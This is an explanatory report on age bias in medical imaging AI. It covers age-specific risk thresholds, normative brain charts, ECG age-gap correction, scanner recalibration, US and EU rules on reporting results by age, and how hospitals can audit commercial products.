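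Suppose a cancer would take ten years to cause trouble, and half of the 80-year-olds at a clinic will live that long. Finding it then does about half as much good on average, so the odds at the threshold double from 1/9 to 2/9, which raises the risk threshold from 10% to 18%. In the worked example, this reduces false alarms at age 80 from 143 to 80 per 1,000, and diseases found from 84 to 74. If a biopsy also did twice as much harm at that age, the threshold would be 31%.

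Ordinary net benefit can't compare how well off two groups are, because testing nobody scores 0 in both, however many people are ill. Benitez-Aurioles, Joules and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding algorithmic fairness for clinical prediction in terms of subgroup net benefit*, therefore put prevalence back in:

subgroup net benefit = (1 − prevalence) + λ × net benefit

λ measures how well treatment works, from 0 if it does nothing to 1 if it leaves patients as well as if they had never been ill. Each group can have its own λ and threshold. In the example, 60-year-olds score 0.98 and 80-year-olds 0.90 without testing. With the best thresholds and a λ of 1, they score 0.99 and 0.97. This shrinks the gap from 0.08 to 0.02, but healthy 80-year-olds still get five times as many false alarms as healthy 60-year-olds.

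### Objections to using age

Age-specific thresholds on the raw score can lead to different treatment for two patients with the same score, which some people object to. The objection is sound when the score corresponds to the same risk for both patients. But if a score of 12% corresponds to a real risk of 6% for one and 12% for the other, a shared threshold treats unequal risks as equal. Recalibrating first and then using one risk threshold meets the objection better than separate thresholds on the raw score do.

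Leaving personal characteristics out of a risk score, as some prefer, can lead to worse decisions for patients. Chohlas-Wood and colleagues tested this with race in a model of diabetes risk, where screening is worthwhile above a risk of 1.5%. Without race in the model, nearly 14% of Asian patients would have missed a screening likely to benefit them, and about 9% of white patients would have been sent to one likely to do them net harm. Leaving out age should cause similar errors, since age affects the risk of many diseases even more strongly than race does.

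The diabetes model also shows how separate thresholds can go wrong. To miss the same share of diabetes in both groups, doctors would have to screen white patients above a risk of 0.9% and Asian patients only above 2.5%, which would leave some people in both groups worse off. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues found a similar problem when they simulated sending a random 5% of people to a diabetes prevention programme. The gap in net benefit between ethnic groups narrowed, but only because needless referrals reduced the net benefit for both the best-off and the worst-off group.

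A clinic that raised its threshold at 70 would treat a woman differently from the day she reached that age. A formula such as age times 10 avoids this sudden change by raising the threshold gradually. Laws on age discrimination may restrict either approach.

The strongest objection to a higher threshold for older people is that it misses more disease. In the worked example it misses 14 more of every 100 sick 80-year-olds, and a formula that counts remaining years can look like a judgement that their lives matter less. One reply is that the shared threshold harms older people too, by sending half of the healthy ones for tests. The formula can also be limited to what the patient stands to gain or lose, leaving out the patient's value to anyone else. But 80-year-olds vary widely in health, so an average life expectancy will be wrong for many of them. A doctor who knows that a patient is fit,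 or that she would want even a small cancer found, has good reason to use a lower threshold for her.

When there aren't enough scans, lowering the threshold for one group means raising it for others. Benitez-Aurioles and colleagues modelled lung cancer screening in which the best threshold would select 4.8% of people but only 3% could have a scan. They lowered the threshold for the most deprived fifth of the population and raised it for everyone else. Between the most extreme settings, the total benefit varied by only 0.8 per 10,000 people, while the benefit to the most deprived fifth varied by 4.2. The choice would be less clear for age groups. Older people have more disease to begin with, which favours giving them a larger share of the scans, but each of them may gain fewer years from a scan.

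## Should a score compare patients with healthy people of the same age?

Developers can build age into the score instead of adjusting the threshold, so that the score measures how much a patient's scan differs from those of healthy people of the same age. This can give healthy people of every age the same chance of being flagged. But it requires a good sample of healthy older people, who are hard to find, and a patient whose scan is normal for their age can still have a high risk of disease.

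### Giving the model the patient's age

Wood and colleagues expected a model trained only on healthy young adults to mistake normal ageing for disease. Their own head MRI model receives each patient's age, and its training labels came from radiologists' reports, which call a finding normal or excessive for the patient's age. The model could therefore learn to make the same adjustment for age.

Their network turns a scan into a list of features, adds the age to the list, and computes the score in a final layer:

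log odds of "abnormal" = weighted sum of image features + *v* × age + constant

If *v* is negative, the same scan gets a lower score for a patient aged 80 than for one aged 40. The age term doesn't depend on what the scan shows, so it lowers the log odds by as much for a brain tumour as for a few white spots, even though a tumour is no more normal at 80 than at 40. A clear tumour would still score high. The earlier layers can also estimate age from the image and make finer distinctions.

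The value of *v* depends on the ages in the training data. In the worked example, ageing adds 0.5 per decade to a measurement *x* and the disease adds 2. The log odds of disease are then

2*x* − 2 − (decades after age 60) + log odds of the disease at that age

| Training data | Change in log odds per decade of age, at the same *x* |
|---|---|
| Disease equally common at every age | −1 |
| Prevalence of 2% at 60 and 10% at 80 | −0.15 |
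| Odds of disease 1 to 4 at 50 and 4 to 1 at 70, as in the shortcut example | +0.4 |

In the second row, the allowance for normal ageing and the higher prevalence nearly cancel each other out. In the third, an age input would raise older patients' scores because of how researchers assembled the collection.

Tests of giving a model the patient's age have had mixed results. Adding age as an input helped Falahati and colleagues' Alzheimer's classifier less than age detrending did. In *CADD*, Lawry Aguila, Ijishakin and colleagues (2025) trained a network to redraw brain scans as healthy ones, and scored each patient by the difference between the real scan and the redrawn one. Adding the patient's age and sex left the AUROC at 0.605 on UK Biobank scans and changed it from 0.587 to 0.585 on ADNI scans. It raised the AUROC from 0.714 to 0.763 on scans from a Tokyo hospital, but that test had only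 58 patients and 32 healthy people.

With a simpler network, adding age and sex lowered the AUROC on ADNI from 0.580 to 0.558. A drop like this doesn't necessarily mean the model got worse at detecting disease. If the patients are older than the controls, treating old age as abnormal raises a model's AUROC. Lawry Aguila and colleagues note that whether healthy ageing should count as abnormal depends on the purpose of the model.

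### The healthy range at each age

Normative modelling starts from healthy people only. Researchers measure a part of the body in thousands of them, then fit one curve for the average at each age and another for the spread. A patient's normative score is the distance from the average for their age:

*z* = (patient's value − average at that age) ÷ standard deviation at that age

The score can also be a percentile, the share of healthy people of that age with a lower value. *Normative Modelling in Neuroimaging* (Alyas, Horsley and colleagues, 2025) compares the method to the growth charts doctors use for children's height.

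Take the volume of the hippocampus, which both ageing and Alzheimer's disease shrink, with these invented numbers:

| | Age 60 | Age 80 |
|---|---|---|
| Average in healthy people | 3.8 ml | 3.2 ml |
| Standard deviation | 0.40 ml | 0.45 ml |
| *z* of a patient with 2.9 ml | −2.25 | −0.67 |
| Percentile of that patient | 1st | 25th |
| Volume at the 5th percentile | 3.14 ml | 2.46 ml |

A volume of 2.9 ml is very unusual at age 60 but ordinary at 80. A clinic that flags everyone below the 5th percentile for their age will flag 5% of healthy people at both ages, so the false positive rate is the same by design. Age detrending adjusts only for the average at each age, while a normative score also accounts for the wider spread among older people.

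Parker, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizable MRI normative modelling to detect age-inappropriate neurodegeneration*, built charts of this kind from 56,173 people, ranging from before birth to age 100. The charts cover the thickness of each region of the cortex, the brain's outer layer, and the volumes of the hippocampus and amygdala. Doctors usually judge by eye whether a brain has shrunk more than is normal for its age, and they often disagree. The charts give them a percentile for each region instead.

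### Two scores for the same bone

Doctors report bone density in two ways. The T-score compares a patient's bone density with that of healthy young adults, and the Z-score compares it with that of people of the same age. In older women, a T-score of −2.5 or below means osteoporosis.

Suppose hip density averages 0.86 g/cm² in young women and 0.62 in 80-year-old women, with a standard deviation of 0.12 in both groups. An 80-year-old with a density of 0.54 has a T-score of −2.7 and a Z-score of −0.7. She has osteoporosis, although a quarter of women her age have lower density. In this example, 31% of 80-year-old women have a T-score of −2.5 or below. Fewer than 1% would have a Z-score that low, and the share would be the same at every age.

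Doctors diagnose osteoporosis with the T-score, which compares a patient's bone density with that of healthy young adults, because weak bones can break even when they are typical for the patient's age. A very low Z-score, which compares the patient with people of the same age, is a reason to look for a cause other than ageing, such as a hormone disorder or a medicine. Image scores involve the same choice. Comparing a patient with people of the same age helps a doctor judge whether something besides ageing is shrinking the patient's brain, but a doctor deciding on a biopsy needs the patient's actual risk.

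### Age gaps and their built-in error

An age-gap score is the age that a model estimates from an image or other recording, minus the patient's real age. Researchers interpret a positive gap as a sign of disease or of faster ageing.

These models tend to overestimate the age of young people and underestimate the age of old people. When a recording could come from a person of 60, 70 or 80, the estimate with the smallest average error lies between those ages, closer to the ones most common in the training data.

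Barthels, Verhofstadt and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-predicted ECG age gap as a biomarker*, measured this error in a network that estimates age from ECGs. On 117,539 patients of a Belgian hospital, it was wrong by 7.9 years on average, and the correlation between the gap and real age was −0.54. A straight line described most of the error:

estimated age = 17.7 + 0.675 × real age

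| Real age | Average estimate | Average gap |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 38.0 | +8.0 |
| 55 | 54.8 | −0.2 |
| 80 | 71.7 | −8.3 |

If a clinic flagged everyone with a gap of 8 years or more, about half of 30-year-olds would qualify, but an 80-year-old would need an estimate 16 years above the average for that age. The uncorrected gap therefore flags too many healthy young people and misses sick older ones, which is the opposite of the bias in the mammogram scores described earlier.

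Barthels and colleagues corrected the gap in two steps:

1. Subtract the estimate that the line gives for the patient's age, instead of the real age. An 80-year-old with an estimated age of 76 then goes from a gap of −4 to one of +4.3.
2. Average the remaining gap at each year of age and subtract that too, because the line doesn't fit equally well everywhere. The team pooled everyone over 95, since there were so few of them.

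The correlation with age fell to 0.00, and the medical findings reversed. The table compares patients whose gap was well below zero with those whose gap was well above zero, using a cut-off close to the model's average error.

| | Gap well below zero | Gap well above zero |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes, uncorrected gap | 24.0% | 20.9% |
| Diabetes, corrected gap | 19.4% | 26.8% |
| High blood pressure, uncorrected gap | 69.6% | 56.6% |
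| High blood pressure, corrected gap | 55.2% | 69.7% |

Before the correction, people whose hearts seemed older than their real age lived longer, because they were mostly young. When the team included real age in the survival analysis, the corrected and uncorrected gaps gave nearly the same result. Each extra year of gap was associated with a death rate about 2% higher.

The correction removes the average error at each age, but individual estimates are still off by 6.6 years on average, down from 7.9. Barthels and colleagues warn that the method may correct too much when the underlying model is weak.

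Even after training on 435,203 recordings from four continents, the model in *Explainable age prediction using a transformer trained on diverse global electrocardiograms* (Berger, Preuer and colleagues, 2026) tended to underestimate the age of older people. In two Brazilian datasets, people whose predicted age was at least 8 years above their actual age had about twice the death rate of others, after adjustment for age and sex. The adjustment makes the comparison fairer, but an 8-year cut-off will still pick out younger people more readily than older ones if the gap isn't corrected for this bias.

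An age gap also reduces a whole image to one number. Venkatesh, Madarkar and Mopuri (2026) point out in *BrainNorm* that diseases affecting different parts of the brain can produce the same gap.

### Hidden disease in the reference group

All these scores depend on who counts as healthy. In the hippocampus example, suppose 20% of the supposedly healthy 80-year-olds have an early, undiagnosed disease that has shrunk the hippocampus by 0.8 ml. The average volume falls from 3.20 to 3.04 ml, and the standard deviation rises from 0.45 to 0.55. A patient whose hippocampus measures 2.4 ml moves from the 4th percentile to about the 12th, so a clinic that flags the lowest 5% no longer flags that patient. If undiagnosed disease becomes more common with age, the chart understates abnormality most at the ages when patients are most likely to be ill.

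In September 2026, Snel and Schulz tested how much the choice of healthy people matters. They trained models to estimate the ages of UK Biobank volunteers, using brain MRI measurements for two diseases and blood chemistry for two others. People with a disease should have a larger age gap than healthy people of the same age and sex. For each disease, the method works like this:

1. Train a model on 40,000 people with no diagnosis of the disease.
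2. Estimate, for each of the 40,000, how leaving that person out would change the separation between patients and healthy people. The separation is the difference between their average gaps, divided by the standard deviation.
3. Remove the 10% whose absence would increase the separation most, and retrain the model.
4. Measure the separation again in patients and healthy people who played no part in step 2.

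| Disease | Data | Separation, before → after | Approximate AUROC, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type 2 diabetes | Blood | 0.60 → 1.44 | 0.66 → 0.85 |
| Chronic kidney disease | Blood | 0.36 → 0.92 | 0.60 → 0.74 |
| Multiple sclerosis | Brain MRI | 0.67 → 0.87 | 0.68 → 0.73 |
| Disease of the brain's blood vessels | Brain MRI | 0.33 → 0.38 | 0.59 → 0.61 |

The AUROCs are calculated from the separations, assuming the gaps follow bell curves. Removing the same number of people at random changed almost nothing, so the gain depends on which people the method removes. The gain was much smaller for the brain scans than for the blood tests.

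Snel and Schulz hypothesize that the removed people had undiagnosed disease. In the diabetes test, the removed people's blood sugar was raised by only 0.16 standard deviations. In the kidney test, they showed no clear signs of poorer health, and the largest difference was in ethnicity. The method also uses patients with the disease to decide whom to remove, so some of the gain may come from tuning the model to that disease, which would make its norm a less general picture of health.

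Hidden changes in the reference group can also affect whole-image models. When Lawry Aguila and colleagues' network redrew scans, it didn't fully remove white-matter spots, possibly because some of the healthy people in its training data had them.

Stricter rules about who counts as healthy create the opposite problem. If a chart is based on people as fit as the few volunteers who met Mueller and colleagues' criteria, it can make an ordinary 80-year-old look ill. That would bring back the false positives the comparison was meant to remove.

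### Few healthy people over 85

Reference groups often stop before the ages where the comparison matters most. *Neurofind*, a free tool that scores brain scans, uses healthy people aged 20 to 80. None of the three collections in *The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* includes anyone aged 83 or older.

Small samples give unreliable cut-offs. If researchers estimated the 5th percentile from 20 people over 85, the cut-off could easily flag anywhere from 1% to 16% of healthy people that age instead of 5%. With 200 people, the range would be about 3% to 8%. Fitting a smooth curve across all ages narrows the range, because data from younger people help determine the curve's shape. But the accuracy of the cut-off at 90 then depends partly on whether the curve continues as the researchers assumed.

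*The influence of sample size and covariate distributions on neuroanatomical normative modeling* tested how sample size and age mix affect brain charts by fitting them to groups of 5 to 692 healthy people. The charts became stable at about 200 people. Adapting a chart based on 42,747 UK Biobank volunteers reduced that number to about 50. Groups with too many younger people harmed the charts most and put more healthy people below the bottom 2.5% line. Low values usually suggest disease in these charts, so a reference group that is too young is likely to cause false positives in older people.

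### Recalibrating for each scanner

Scanners differ in how thick or large they make the same brain look, so a chart from one set of hospitals can be wrong at another. Sharma, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Transferable conditional brain charts link cortico-subcortical structure to Alzheimer's disease progression*, fitted charts of cortical thickness to 21,351 healthy people from 216 sites, then tested them at six new sites. Healthy people should have an average *z* of 0, but at the new sites their averages ranged from −0.19 to −0.89, so their cortex looked too thin. At an average of −0.89, about 14% of healthy people would fall below a cut-off meant to flag 2.5%.

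The team corrected the charts with scans of healthy people from each new site. With 20 people per site, every site's average score was within 0.34 of zero, and with 100, within 0.19. Even an average of −0.34 would put about 5% of healthy people below the line meant to mark the lowest 2.5%.

Recommendations for how many healthy people are needed to calibrate other charts vary. Parker and colleagues cite a figure of about 100 per scanner. Alyas and colleagues calibrated a chart with random groups of healthy people and checked whether it reproduced the difference between epilepsy patients and healthy people found in a large earlier study. Fewer than 30% of the results fell within that study's margin of error with groups of 10, and half did with groups of 30.

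The volunteers for calibration are often young. Parker and colleagues calibrated a scanner with 212 scans of healthy people, whose median age was 31, and then used it to score people with dementia. This calibration works only if the scanner shifts measurements by the same amount at every age, and Alyas and colleagues advise checking whether healthy people's scores still vary with age. In their test, calibrating with people over 40 instead of under 40 gave similar results. But all the patients in that test were under 40, so it is weak evidence about 80-year-olds.

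### What recent brain models detect

Venkatesh and colleagues trained BrainNorm on about 38,000 scans of healthy UK Biobank volunteers. The model learns how each of 218 brain regions normally looks at each age, then scores a patient by the regions that differ most from the norm. The team compared BrainNorm with an older statistical method that uses the volume, surface area and thickness of brain regions. They tested both methods as trained, and again after adjusting them with data from healthy people in the same study as the patients. The table gives the AUROCs.

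| Comparison | Older method, as trained | Older method, adjusted | BrainNorm, as trained | BrainNorm, adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's or healthy, MIRIAD study | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.71 | 0.94 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, ADNI study | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.55 | 0.72 |
| Alzheimer's or healthy, AIBL study | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.50 | 0.71 |
| Frontotemporal dementia or healthy | 0.68 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.84 |
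| Mild impairment that progresses or stays stable | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
| Parkinson's or healthy | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.53 |

Without adjustment, BrainNorm was no better than chance at detecting Alzheimer's disease in one study and barely better in another. After adjustment, it detected some diseases well, but neither method could detect Parkinson's disease. These AUROCs pool patients of different ages, so they don't show whether false positives were equally common at all ages.

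The team got better results by training a simple classifier on BrainNorm's deviations in all 218 regions, using labelled patients. The AUROC rose to between 0.93 and 0.98 for Alzheimer's disease and to 0.66 for Parkinson's disease. But training on labelled patients brings back the risk that the classifier will use age as a shortcut. The deviations still contained some information about age, since younger and older people tended to lie on different sides when the team plotted them.

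Other results are also moderate. In *Neurofind*, only 55.2% of patients with Alzheimer's disease had very extreme scores. The charts of Sharma and colleagues helped predict which ADNI participants would develop dementia, even after the team accounted for a standard clinical rating of impairment.

### Normal for age, but at high risk

A patient can be typical for their age and still be in danger, because the typical risk at that age is high. In the ECG study by Barthels and colleagues, the death rate rose by about 10% for each year of real age after 50, but by only 2% for each year that the heart seemed older than average for the patient's age (the corrected gap). By those figures, an 80-year-old whose heart seems ten years younger than average for their age has about 4.5 times the death rate of a 60-year-old whose heart seems ten years older than average.

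The same applies to a diagnosis. In the earlier example of a calibrated model, the disease affects 2% of 60-year-olds and 10% of 80-year-olds, and *x* is already adjusted for normal ageing, so it works as a normative score. A patient with an *x* of 1.5 is at the 93rd percentile for their age whether they are 60 or 80, but their risk of disease is about 5% at 60 and 23% at 80.

A comparison group can also be too similar to the patient. Sharma and colleagues made a second set of charts that compared each person's cortex with that of healthy people who had similar volumes in deeper structures such as the hippocampus. This accounted for nearly all the cortical thinning in people with dementia, because the disease shrinks both the cortex and the deeper structures. Matching by age can cause a milder form of this problem. If most old people have some degree of a disease, comparing a patient with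 others of the same age will make it look normal.

Developers can provide both kinds of score by calculating the normative score first, then combining it with the prevalence at the patient's age to get a calibrated risk, as in the example. A report could show both numbers, as bone density reports do. A doctor could use the percentile to see whether the scan is unusual for the patient's age, and the risk to help decide whether to order a further test.

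## Who has to check for age bias, and what is reported?

Neither US nor EU law yet requires the makers of imaging AI in general to publish error rates by age. Since May 2025, US hospitals have had to make reasonable efforts to guard against discrimination by decision tools, including discrimination by age. The EU's main requirements for representative data don't apply to medical devices until August 2028. Few manufacturers or researchers voluntarily publish results by age, so a hospital that wants them usually has to measure them itself.

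| Rule | Whom it binds | Is age in the text? | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Section 1557 rule on decision tools (US) | Hospitals and other providers with federal health funding | Yes | In force |
| FDA guidance on device studies (US) | Nobody, but manufacturers usually follow it | Yes | Advice |
| FDA conditions for breast cancer risk software (US) | Makers of that type of product | "Relevant demographic groups" | In force |
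| Disclosure rule for health-record software (US) | Makers of certified record systems | Yes, as date of birth | Began in January 2025, proposed for removal in December 2025 |
| Medical Device Regulation (EU) | Manufacturers | Only in the rules for clinical studies | In force |
| AI Act duties for high-risk systems (EU) | Manufacturers and hospitals | Not in the article on data | Start on 2 August 2028 |

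### US hospitals

Section 1557 is the anti-discrimination part of the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 US health insurance law. In 2024 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) issued a rule under it that covers "patient care decision support tools". *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions to Use of Automated and Non-Automated Patient Care Decision Support Tools*, from the law firm Crowell & Moring, explains that the term includes paper flowcharts as well as software. Manatt's *HHS Finalizes Antidiscrimination Rules On Patient Care Decision Tools, Including AI* lists risk assessment tools and software that is itself a medical device, so an AI risk score qualifies. McDermott Will & Emery's *10 Takeaways From Section 1557 Nondiscrimination Protections* lists age among the protected characteristics.

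The rule binds organisations that receive HHS funding. That includes any provider paid by Medicare, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *ACA Section 1557 Final Regulations* (2024), and therefore nearly every US hospital. A hospital has three duties:

1. It must not discriminate through its use of a decision tool.
2. It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure age or another protected characteristic.
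3. For each tool it identifies, it must make reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of discrimination.

HHS does not specify a test or a maximum gap in error rates. The second duty is also a poor fit for image models. Wood and colleagues' head MRI network receives the patient's age, so it has an input that measures age. A mammogram model that receives only pixels can infer age from them, but a hospital could argue that none of the model's inputs measures age. The general ban in the first duty would still apply.

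A higher score for older patients isn't automatically unlawful. Section 1557 takes its age protection from the Age Discrimination Act of 1975, which lets a programme take age into account when its normal operation requires this. On that basis, a hospital could probably defend a calibrated score that is higher for older patients because of higher disease prevalence among them, and perhaps an age-specific threshold. It would have a harder time defending extra false alarms caused by badly chosen training controls.

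In October 2025 a federal court struck down the rule's provisions on gender identity. HHS announced in June 2026 that it would continue to enforce the protections against age discrimination.

### What US manufacturers have to show

The FDA decides whether a manufacturer may sell a medical device. Its 2017 guidance on device studies advises manufacturers to enrol patients whose ages reflect those of the patients the device is meant for, and to analyse and report results by age, but manufacturers don't have to follow it. *The current state of demographic subgroup reporting for commercially available AI for radiology* (Walston, Takita and colleagues, 2026) points out that FDA clearance shows that a product performs appropriately for its intended use, not that it is unbiased for particular groups. Manufacturers also don't have to publish the evidence they submit.

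The FDA requires more for some products, such as calibration reports for breast cancer risk software like Allix5. The results don't have to be good, since the FDA authorised Allix5 despite its calibration result for women aged 65 and over. But hospitals can at least read the results and act on them.

HHS also certifies electronic health-record systems. Since January 2025, a certified system that comes with a predictive tool has had to show users whether date of birth is an input, how well the training data represented different groups, and how the developer checked for fairness. The rule applies only to record-system companies and the tools they supply, so it usually would not cover a mammography product bought separately. In December 2025, HHS proposed dropping these disclosures, so a hospital would need to check whether they still apply before relying on them.

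### The European Union before and after 2028

Under the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, manufacturers need clinical evidence that a device works for its intended patients, and they must keep collecting data after it goes on sale. The plan for a clinical study must cover how well its participants represent those patients and describe any vulnerable participants, such as elderly people. There is no general duty to report accuracy by age.

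The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, adds more specific duties for "high-risk" systems. Most AI that scores medical images will be in this category, because EU device law usually requires an outside body to assess such software. The manufacturer must use training and test data that are relevant and sufficiently representative of the people hospitals will use the system on, and must look for biases that could affect health. It must also include performance for specific groups in the instructions, where appropriate. Hospitals must monitor the system in use. The article on data doesn't mention age, but a dataset that stopped at 70 would be hard to call representative if the product was for women up to 80.

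None of these duties applies to medical devices yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them to 2 August 2028 because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The earlier date for medical devices was 2 August 2027, according to the law firm Cooley.

Products first sold before August 2028 get a longer exemption. Manufacturers can keep selling new units without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A mammography product launched in 2027 could therefore still be on sale in 2032 without anyone having checked its training data under the Act. But systems meant for public authorities, which may include some publicly run hospitals, must comply by 2 August 2030.

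The duties could also be reduced before they take effect. By 2 August 2027 the European Commission must specify where existing product law already gives equivalent protection, so that manufacturers can skip the overlapping parts of the Act. The 2026 regulation moved machinery out of most of the Act and into its own product law, and the Commission had proposed a similar move for medical devices in December 2025.

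Since July 2026, the Act has given hospitals a legal basis for using sensitive personal data, such as health records, to detect and correct bias. They may do so only when it is strictly necessary and other data, including anonymised data, would not be enough. They must also protect the data and delete it afterwards. The provision explicitly does not oblige hospitals to look for bias.

### How often results by age are published

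A study by Walston and colleagues, published in June 2026 and reported in the news that September, found that researchers seldom test radiology AI in different patient groups. The team searched for published tests of commercial radiology AI on patients from outside the training data and found 545 studies of 252 products. Only 392 of the studies gave patient numbers by age, sex or race, although Osaka Metropolitan University's press release describes all 545 as studies with demographic data. There were 77 that gave both patient numbers and performance for any such group.

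The figures for age alone are lower still.

| Of 545 studies | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Gave the number of patients in at least two age groups | 79 | 14% |
| Gave performance by age group | 67 | 12% |
| Gave both | 40 | 7% |

In the 27 studies that reported performance without patient numbers, readers can't tell whether a gap between age groups is larger than chance would produce. About 30% of chest radiograph studies reported performance by age, sex or race, compared with 16% of mammography studies and 8% of MRI studies.

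Walston and colleagues found no clear improvement over time in how often studies gave results by age. The odds rose by about 6% per year of publication, which could be due to chance. Studies sponsored by the manufacturer were no more or less likely to give results for patient groups. One author screened the studies for the review. Its search ended in November 2024, so it can't show whether reporting has improved since.

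The team also worked out how much an overall figure can hide. If a group makes up a share *w* of the diseased patients, the lowest sensitivity it could have is

lowest sensitivity = 1 − (1 − overall sensitivity) ÷ *w*

This assumes that the model catches every case outside the group, so that all the misses fall within it. If patients over 80 make up a fifth of the diseased patients and overall sensitivity is 90%, their sensitivity could be as low as 50%. The same reasoning gives a ceiling for false alarms:

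highest FPR = overall FPR ÷ share of healthy patients in the group

If the overall false positive rate (FPR) is 10% and a fifth of the healthy patients are over 80, the FPR in that age group could be as high as 50%. Real gaps will nearly always be smaller, but the overall figures can't rule out one this large. Walston's team used each group's share of all patients for *w*, even for sensitivity, which is measured only in diseased patients. That makes little difference when comparing the sexes, but it would exaggerate the possible shortfall in sensitivity for older patients, who usually make up a larger share of the diseased patients than of the whole test set.

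Many studies are also too small to compare groups of patients. For AI that detects tuberculosis, one team estimated that each group needs about 139 patients with the disease, or about 1,400 patients per group if 10% have it. Of 21 datasets, 14 were probably too small to compare men with women. Comparing four equal age bands would take about 5,600 patients.

The documents the FDA publishes are no more informative. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, reviewed 692 devices approved between 1995 and 2023. For 81.6% of them, the documents did not include study participants' ages. Lunde's *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (2026) covers devices cleared up to December 2025. Only 34 were linked to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time, and the existing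 studies had limited analyses of patient groups.

Missing information about training and validation data matters most for products that compare a patient with healthy people of the same age, because their scores depend on who is in the reference group. HMP Global Learning Network, a medical news site, describes a survey of 24 FDA-authorised devices for Alzheimer's disease and related dementias, 20 of which measure the volume of brain structures. The researchers found no information about the training or validation data for half of the 24 devices. A doctor using one of those 12 can't tell whether its reference group included anyone over 85.

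### What reporting guidelines ask for

Reporting guidelines are checklists for authors that many medical journals ask for, and Walston's team recommends several. TRIPOD+AI, published in 2024 for studies of prediction models, asks authors to report performance with confidence intervals, including for key subgroups such as sociodemographic ones, and to explain how they measured calibration and what they did about fairness. STANDING Together, a set of recommendations on health datasets, asks the people who compile a dataset to document who is in it and who is missing, and asks those who use it to test performance in the groups at risk of harm.

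A study could follow these guidelines and still not show whether a model flags too many healthy older people. An AUROC for patients over 65 would count as a subgroup result, but it would not change if all their scores rose by the same amount. To show over-flagging, a study would also have to report, for each age band, the number of patients with and without the disease, the false positive rate and sensitivity at the threshold clinics use, and the observed-to-expected (O/E) ratio.

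### Checking a closed commercial product

A hospital can audit a closed product with the procedure described earlier, starting with stored images of patients whose follow-up confirmed that they didn't have the disease. The best time to do this is before the product goes into use. Once doctors act on its flags, flagged patients have more tests, so doctors find hidden disease in them more often than in patients the product cleared. If the product returns only a flag, the hospital can calculate its FPR but not its AUROC or calibration. It can also calculate sensitivity if it adds images of patients with the disease.

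It can also put specific questions to the vendor before signing a contract:

- What are the FPR and sensitivity in each age band at the threshold you supply, and how many patients are they based on?
- How old were the diseased and healthy people in the training data, and how did you choose the healthy ones?
- Does the model receive the patient's age?
- Do these results come from the version we are buying?
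- Will you warn us before an update, and can we run the old and new versions side by side?

The last question matters because the FDA can approve a plan for future updates in advance, and the manufacturer can then make them without a new review. Testing both versions on the same images is also much more sensitive than comparing one year's patients with the next. Suppose the old version flags 60 of 400 healthy patients over 80, and the new one flags 84 of the same patients, adding 30 and clearing 6. If both versions were equally likely to flag a healthy patient, those 36 changes would split about evenly, and a split of 30 to 6 is four standard deviations from even. If the two versions had run on different groups of 400 patients, the same rise from 15% to 21% would be only about two standard deviations.

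After deployment, the quickest signal is the share of patients flagged in each age band, because the hospital doesn't have to wait for diagnoses. If the product usually flags 20% of patients over 80 and the hospital sees 400 of them a quarter, chance alone will seldom push that rate above 26%. With only 100 patients a quarter, it could reach 32%, so a small hospital would need to pool several quarters. The flag rate can also rise without more false alarms if the disease becomes more common. With a false positive rate of 16% and a sensitivity of 84%, an increase in prevalence from 10% to 15% would raise the flag rate from 23% to 26%.

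Comparing age bands helps to find out why the rate has risen. If it jumps at every age on the same day, the most likely cause is a new scanner or a changed setting. If it rises only in the oldest patients, the hospital should review their images and repeat the test on confirmed negatives.

Results from a UK breast screening programme show why this is necessary, though they are not broken down by age. In 2023 Clarisse de Vries and colleagues reported running a commercial AI product on three years of the programme's exams. At the threshold set in advance, the product would have recalled 48% of the women, while the programme had recalled 5%. Setting the threshold on local data cut the AI's figure to 13%. A software upgrade on the mammography machines then roughly tripled the AI's recall rate, and the team had to set a separate threshold for each software version. The women were aged about 50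 to 70, so a hospital that screens older women would have to check separately whether such an increase affects them more.
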